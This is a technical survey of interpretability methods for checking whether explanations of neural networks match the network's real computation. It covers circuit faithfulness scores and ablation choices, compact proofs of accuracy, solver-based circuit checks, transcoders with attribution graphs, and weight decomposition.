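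### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this purpose. Three of them set a strict standard:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
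- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, they add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small Transformer, and both passed the tests. The other four came from trained Transformers. A circuit for induction, which continues repeated text, passed the independence and minimality tests. One that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, as did one that GPT-2 small uses to complete phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19"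 with a later year. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and half of those from the year circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

The circuits were still far better than chance. The indirect-object and year circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did.

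Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. The imaginary circuit with margins of 8 and 0 would pass the equivalence test because it outperforms the model on exactly half the prompts. A measure that squares the difference on each prompt before averaging, like Shi and colleagues' faithfulness score, would give it an error of 16. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

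### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers now often search for circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, EAP-IG refines the estimate, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that EAP found less faithful circuits than EAP-IG, although both kinds overlapped heavily with circuits from earlier work. It therefore recommends comparing circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap.

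Different circuits for the same task can all score highly. For the indirect-object task, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) lists circuits of 211 to 1,500 connections that all score between 0.90 and 0.96. A circuit search can also exploit the ablation. A commenter on *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* notes that one can often get the right answer from very few components by choosing what to ablate so that the errors cancel.

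Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the better of two circuits at least gets the higher score. They were concerned about what they call context distortion. A head inside the circuit receives inputs from components outside the circuit, and ablation replaces those inputs, so the head may behave differently than it does in the intact model. A circuit could therefore score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it poorly describes the model's normal computation.

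They compared pairs of circuits of the same size using two measures. The faithfulness score $F$ is higher when the circuit's output probabilities are closer to the model's. The second measure, $Q$, is usually the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model. (For the year task, it is the share of valid answers.) The score misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ if

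$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues first swapped some components of published circuits for others, so that no search method could have caused any ranking errors. With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, the misranking rate for the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit with the higher score had a $Q$ about 26 percentage points lower on average.

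They then compared circuits that the search methods had found for the same four tasks.

| Search method | Misranked with resampling | With mean ablation | With zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

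The resampling results are less alarming than the rates make them seem. With 100 test prompts, a one-point loss is a single prompt, so some reversals may be due to chance. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close decision, while a larger change can leave the answer the same when the decision isn't close.

To test whether context distortion contributes, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point in $Q$ and that the score misranked on two separate sets of prompts. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was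 enough, typically those leading into a single component.

The replaced inputs clearly affect the ranking, but the search tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, which might be enough to reverse some correct rankings too. The figure of 96 may therefore overstate how often context distortion is the main cause.

Context distortion also affects the reference measure $Q$, because Geng and colleagues measured it with resampled activations outside the circuit. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Their results show that one behavioural measure often conflicts with another, but don't establish which circuit is closer to the model's algorithm.

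### A circuit that outperforms the model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B learns made-up labels from examples. A prompt might put "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then end with a new sentence for the model to label. According to the paper, attention heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at its label. "Reader" heads then attend to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them, while "brake" heads suppress the most recent label.

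They tested the circuit by replacing the output of all other heads at the final position. Earlier positions ran as usual, so the test covered how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them. They measured the margin as the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. With resampling, the results were:

| Heads kept at the final position | Margin with rare words as labels | Margin with symbols as labels |
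|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 heads | 0.47 lower | 0.28 lower |
| 189 heads | 1.26 higher | 0.89 higher |

The circuit of 189 heads more than doubled the model's margin because the heads it left out reduce the margin on balance. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers that matter. It contains enough to solve the task, but without those heads it doesn't fully account for the model's margin. The smaller circuit is more faithful by Wang and colleagues' formula, which counts any gap between the circuit and the full model as an error.

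The replacement values mattered here too. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, the circuit they were testing at that stage did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. Even averages over the right kind of prompt could shift the margin by up to 1 if the prompts had different pairs of labels.

### Changing the prompts

A circuit may also score well only on the kind of prompt used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, both circuits transferred to the other version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

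In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything. The model may use different mechanisms for the two cases, or the circuit may contain only part of a broader mechanism.

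A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. The mixed circuit's scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms. A researcher who assumed that the model uses the same algorithm for every prompt in a dataset could easily describe such a circuit as a single mechanism.

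### What known circuits can calibrate

Researchers can check a faithfulness score by testing it on a network whose algorithm is already known, such as a Tracr model, where a program determines the weights. But even in Tracr models, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x".

One connection in this model runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the tokens' positions from it. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves them, and the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which deletes them. An earlier benchmark counted the connection as part of the true circuit but evaluated search methods that relied on resampling, so those methods looked less accurate than they were. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation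 for the search and for the reference circuit, all three methods they tested found the circuit perfectly.

InterpBench provides partly artificial Transformers with specified circuits. Here too, a list of connections does not fully determine which circuit a researcher should test. In one of these models, the original test keeps whole components, including outputs that the list leaves out, so Geng and colleagues had to expand the list from 30 connections to 587 to reproduce that test.

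Known circuits are most useful for exposing an unreliable score. In another InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the specified circuit with edited versions. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons, even though its answers matched the model's less often than the better circuit's did, by an average of 61 percentage points.

Good results on these models are less informative, because trained language models can be harder to analyse. The specified circuits in InterpBench reproduced at least 97% of their models' answers with resampling, while the published circuit for Python documentation reproduced only 34%. Among circuits found by the search methods, Geng and colleagues' score misranked 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench and 18.0% in the pretrained models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and circuits also differed, but an error rate on InterpBench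 could be much lower than the rate on a real language model.

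## Can an account be turned into a proof about the network?

A faithfulness score depends on which prompts a researcher tests and on what replaces the ablated activations. A proof can avoid both choices by covering every possible input and assuming the worst about anything the account leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging accounts by the proofs they make possible.

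A researcher can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input and counting the right answers. This takes no understanding of the network, but the proof is very long. An account that captures how the network computes should let the researcher reason about many inputs at once, which makes the proof shorter.

### Verifiers, tightness and length

The proof relies on a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an account $\pi$ and returns a number. Wu and colleagues, who used the method on their permutation networks, require that

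$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

for every network and every account, including false ones. A researcher proves on paper that the program has this property, and running it on a particular network completes the proof. A false account can make the bound uselessly low, but it can never make the bound too high.

The tightness of a bound is the bound divided by the network's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. It doesn't include the work of finding the account, so an account that took months to find can still give a short proof.

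In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross uses running the network on only some of the inputs as the baseline for an account. Running it on half of them can prove a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50%, and running it on a tenth can prove at most 10%. An account helps if it proves a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of the network with the most damaging values they could take.

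### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' test case was a Transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP or layer normalisation. They trained 151 of these networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

In their account, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of which number comes last, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller. Copying a number raises its own logit about 21.7 above the average of the others.

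For the input 12, 11, 11, 11, these averages give 53% of the attention to the 12, which puts the logit for 12 about 1.5 above the logit for 11. The last number also has a small direct effect on the output through the residual stream. A proof has to show that this effect doesn't favour 11 by more than 1.5, since that would reverse the answer.

The brute-force proof runs all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For a given wrong answer, let $v_n$ be the amount by which copying the number $n$ favours it over the right answer, and let $d$ be the same quantity for the direct route. If $e_n$ is the exponential of the attention score, and we ignore the order of the numbers, the right answer wins when

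$$\frac{\sum e_n v_n}{\sum e_n} + d < 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \sum e_n (v_n + d) < 0.$$

Write $g(n)$ for $e_n(v_n + d)$. For the input 30, 10, 20, 25, the sum is

$$\tfrac12\big[g(30) + 2g(10) + g(25)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(30) + 2g(20) + g(25)\big].$$

The sum for the mixed input lies between the sums for 30, 10, 10, 25 and for 30, 20, 20, 25. If the network gets both of these inputs right, it must also get the mixed one right. The verifier can therefore check only inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes the most harmful order, which weakens the result only slightly because position hardly affects these networks. The number of cases is now on the order of $64^3$, or about 262,000, instead of $64^4$.

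To shorten the proof further, the verifier must use the account to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the verifier can assume the head copies whichever of them does the most harm. It can also assume the worst direct effect for any last number instead of checking each pair of largest and last numbers.

These shortcuts loosen the bound because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose two contributions to the right answer's lead are 5 and 0 when the largest number is odd, and 0 and 5 when it is even. The lead is always 5, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the bound for the proof based on pairs drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

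They tried 102 strategies in all. The table gives their estimates for a selection, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores by one simple pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
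| Also approximate the direct route | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Check pairs, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The approximations in the last three rows would save work with a larger vocabulary, but they save little or nothing here.

The proof based on three numbers also extends to longer lists. It guaranteed accuracy of at least 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. Running the network on every list of twenty numbers would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

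However, the 95.3% bound is weak evidence for the account. The averaging argument holds for any Transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, and the only learned fact that keeps the bound high is that position matters little. The argument doesn't use the fact that the head attends to large numbers. The proofs that use this fact guarantee 70.2% at best. Among those that approximate the attention scores by one pattern, the bound was tighter for networks whose scores fitted the pattern better. This suggests that a more faithful account does give a tighter bound when the proof relies on it.

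### Why small errors add up

The attention scores are the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query and key matrices, and the embedding again. The main pattern in this product is about 620 times as large as the next one, so it alone approximates the scores very accurately. But the verifier has to multiply out the matrices to confirm this. Simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the four remainders would take less computation.

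Each remainder is small and looks like random noise. In the actual product, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case proof must also cover the case where they don't. For example, suppose the remainders were 32-dimensional matrices whose entries all had the same size and random signs. Each entry of their product would be a sum of $32^3$, or 32,768, terms of equal size. That sum would typically be about 181 times the size of one term, but it would be 32,768 times that size if all the terms had the same sign.

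Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across a network. If so, adding layers would make the problem worse.

In the AXRP interview, Gross suggests further training to suppress noise that does nothing. This would not work for noise from other circuits, because those circuits may be useful elsewhere. Another option is to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

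### What failed proofs revealed about permutation networks

Wu and colleagues turned both the coset account and their own account, in which neurons compare values from a shared list, into verifiers. Each verifier works as follows:

1. Use the account to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find a lower limit on the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
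4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

There are $120^2$, or 14,400, pairs of permutations. In the shared-list account, the idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to complete the second step for every pair. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

The coset account proved nothing about any of the 100 networks. The shared-list account proved an average accuracy of 50.4% across all 100, with an average of 91.7% for the 55 networks that had the proposed structure and nearly zero for the rest.

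Of the exceptions these failures exposed, the networks without a single shared list had higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a worse solution. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons in the networks with missing pairs of vectors approximate an integral, as Yip and colleagues found for modular addition.

A loose bound is not strong evidence against an account. Only 45 networks had a bound of 95% or more, and about ten others had a lower bound even though they appeared to fit the account. The verifier for the coset account also had to assume the worst case for everything that account does not specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of those assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

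A tight bound is better evidence. It guarantees the network's accuracy, and a lucky choice of prompts or a search for an alignment map cannot inflate it. Because this verifier uses less computation than running every input, it has to show from the weights that the real network stays close to the idealised one. A lookup table of the network's answers could not provide this shortcut. But the theorem is about outputs, so it does not directly establish that the network computes the proposed intermediate quantities. A different account could also lead to an equally short proof.

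### Checking circuits with a solver

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to a claim and either returns one or proves that none exists. The claims concern circuits for small tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For a specified set of inputs, the solver checks that:

- the circuit always gives the same answer as a simple reference program;
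- irrelevant changes to the input never change the answer;
- each of the circuit's connections affects the answer for at least one input;
- no sufficiently small change to the final residual stream changes the answer.

Somani did this in three settings. In the simplest, Somani gave the solver the circuit's own equations. This worked for a Transformer with about 8,000 parameters, where the quotation circuit had three connections and a similar circuit for brackets had six. There were only 128 inputs per task, so running them all would have settled the first claim. The solver was more useful for the last claim, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

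When a circuit was too complicated to encode, Somani trained a small network to imitate its answers and compared this stand-in with a proposed program. A program for quotations had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found that it failed on a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit and the stand-in closed the quotation with a single quotation mark, while the program used a double one. The program's answer looks correct for the task, but it differs from the circuit's, so the program doesn't accurately describe the circuit. For bracket counting, the solver found no disagreement between the program and the stand-in.

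The third setting changes the model itself. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 small, modified to make it easier to verify. Circuits extracted from it were often nearly right. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right kept all 144 attention heads. Somani then replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs and retrained only those heads' remaining weights. The final quotation circuit, which had three connections and used one of these heads, passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds.

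Before the replacement, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with both heads removed, so it already had another way to solve most of them. Somani does not claim that the original heads followed the programs. The proof shows that the modified model contains a circuit that works as described, but it does not show how the original model solved the task.

### How far proofs have scaled

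In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge accounts because these proofs measure both accuracy and simplicity. They also say that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

Proofs about larger networks usually cover only small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in image models that provably stay close to the full model throughout such neighbourhoods. Circuits found by sampling, in contrast, could be broken by even tiny changes to the input.

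Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated names, according to the indirect-object account. They allowed every entry of the input embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. For one head, they proved on all 60 prompts that the position receiving the most attention stayed the same, but for the other they could prove this on only one prompt. They estimate that even changes two to four times as large would cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any other actual sentence.

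In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far simpler networks trained to imitate parts of GPT-2 could differ from the originals. They had to treat each layer separately because current verifiers cannot handle the full model.

For proofs of overall performance, another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new verifier by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, then

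$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the error in predicting its features from those of the layer before. If four layers in a row could each triple a difference, an initial error could grow 81-fold. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but none for the model as a whole.

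## Do simplified replacements compute the way the original does?

In a large language model, a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This makes it hard to explain the model in terms of individual neurons. Researchers therefore often train a simpler model to imitate parts of the original and interpret that instead. The resulting account describes the replacement model, and they still have to check whether it also describes the original.

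### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a replacement for an MLP that predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature responds to one direction in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to the output. Training penalises errors in the output and the number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

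Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ lists the feature activations in layer $k$, the predicted MLP output in layer $l$ is

$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^k.$$

Language models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole series. On one prompt about capital cities, this shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

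Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP in the small model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model predicted the right token, but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer.

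A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on a single prompt. It corrects the transcoder's prediction of each MLP's output by adding an error term, the difference between the real output and the prediction on that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it for any set of features.

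The remaining computation is easy to trace because the input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The full graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

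The graph leaves out some of the computation even before pruning. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. And because the attention patterns are frozen, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens.

### Testing the graphs on the original

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. More generally, they compared the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

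They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the later effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did worse on this comparison, even though they reproduced the original's outputs better. Choosing a replacement by its outputs alone could therefore favour one that responds less like the original to such changes.

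These experiments kept the attention patterns fixed too, so they did not test the part of the computation that the graphs leave out.

*Circuit Tracing* also gives an example of how a shorter graph can mislead. The correct completion of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so the graph no longer shows this reinforcement. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

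### A transcoder that memorises

Olah examined the problem in a network whose mechanism is known exactly. It computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two ReLU neurons:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data for the transcoder, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the data identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now also learned a feature of the form

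$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this feature has an activation of $3 - 2 = 1$ on the repeated point and outputs $p$, which is the right answer. On $(1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ its activation is zero. The transcoder has memorised the point, but the original network processes it like any other input.

The sparsity penalty encourages memorising a repeated point because that takes one active feature, while computing the answer the original way takes three, one for each nonzero entry. This difference matters more when the point is more common or the penalty is stronger, and Olah found that the product of the point's frequency and the penalty's strength determined whether a memorising feature appeared. The ordinary features for those three entries also shifted to stay inactive on the repeated point.

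Comparing outputs on the repeated point would not reveal the difference, but a small change to the input would. If the first entry rises from 1 to 1.1, the original outputs 1.1, 1 and 1 for the first three entries. The memorising feature in the example outputs 1.1 for all three. A Jacobian is a table of all such sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For these three entries, the Jacobians at $p$ are

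$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here that sum is 6, so memorising no longer gives a low loss. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute in a large model, but comparing how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions gives the same penalty on average. In Olah's experiment, the memorising feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three entries were still slightly inaccurate.

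Olah describes these results as preliminary and points out two difficulties. Training might satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain many small sensitivities that are side effects of this sharing. Copying them would make the transcoder more complicated without describing the mechanism any better.

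### Skipping intermediate steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps, because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network that has weights set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

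$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, so $i = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is zero.

Per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features detected the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly. Four others detected when a pair matched. This replacement implies that the network looks up the answer from the original inputs in a single step, but breaking the connection between the two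 layers in the real network destroys the answer.

The reason is the training penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by joining everything a feature writes to different layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features with the same activation, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 9. Extending an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new one later, even if the original model computes something new in the later layer.

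Results from real models are consistent with this. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while the per-layer graphs spread the attribution fairly evenly across layers.

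The two kinds of graph also showed different ways for Gemma to complete "sublicense, and/or" with "sell" when reciting the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph contained no such verb features and made the answer look purely memorised. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence, so these features also influence text that the model has not memorised.

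This supports the per-layer graph, but nobody knows the true algorithm in Gemma, and per-layer transcoders could introduce intermediate steps that the model doesn't compute. The paper calls its evidence from real models preliminary. Separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer might help, but a researcher who tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active features were distributed.

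### Training the original to be sparse

Gao and colleagues (2025) made the original model easier to read instead of replacing it. They trained Transformers in which nearly all of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. They then pruned each model to find a small circuit for a narrow task. These circuits were smaller than those in ordinary Transformers with the same performance on the task, and people could follow them. Their connections are the model's own weights, so there is no second architecture that might compute differently. However, researchers have to train a special model to use this method, and what they learn about it may not apply to an existing one.

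A replication in 2026 also found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. But it found several signs that the pruned circuits worked differently from the models they came from:

- Pruning could produce a circuit for a task the model had never learned. The circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".
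- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit could manage without this because it had kept only values that were close to zero everywhere except at names.
- Some nodes had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

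The clearest problem appeared on new prompts. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people had different genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and got nearly every prompt wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it must have been computing the answer differently.

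These findings are mainly evidence against searching for the smallest circuit that does the task, and they do not show that sparse weights are unhelpful. The replication also set pruned activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages. The replication's author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

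### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the original architecture and divide its weights into simpler parts. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each part $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far the input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent superposition. Adding the remainder $\Delta$ to the sum of the parts gives exactly the original weights, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

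There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method also requires that the model need only a few parts on any input. A second network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training pushes these values down, but the model must still give nearly the same output when each part is multiplied by any number between $g$ and 1. Parts with an importance of 0 can therefore be kept, shrunk or removed in any combination, while those with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged.

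This test is much stricter than most circuit tests, which remove all the unneeded parts together and can therefore miss parts that cancel each other out. It counts such parts as important.

The requirement also rules out memorisation, in which a separate part for each training input produces the right output by itself. Such a part would work with all the others switched off, but leaving some of them on would spoil the output. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random ones and an adversarial search that adjusts the multipliers to do as much damage as possible.

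Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They found about 10,000 parts in use across 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token.

| Version of the model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unneeded parts scaled at random | 2.84 |
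| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The selected parts are therefore missing much of what the model learned later.

This decomposition had a lower loss than transcoders with similar sparsity when each method used its usual training objective, but the advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched. Allowing the decomposition eight times as many parts hardly changed how many it used, whereas transcoders used almost all the extra features they were given, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. This suggests that the decomposition's parts depend more on the model and less on a researcher's choice of size.

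The parts can also span several attention heads. One query part and one key part together direct attention towards recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. An account that attributed this behavior to a single head would leave out some of the mechanism.

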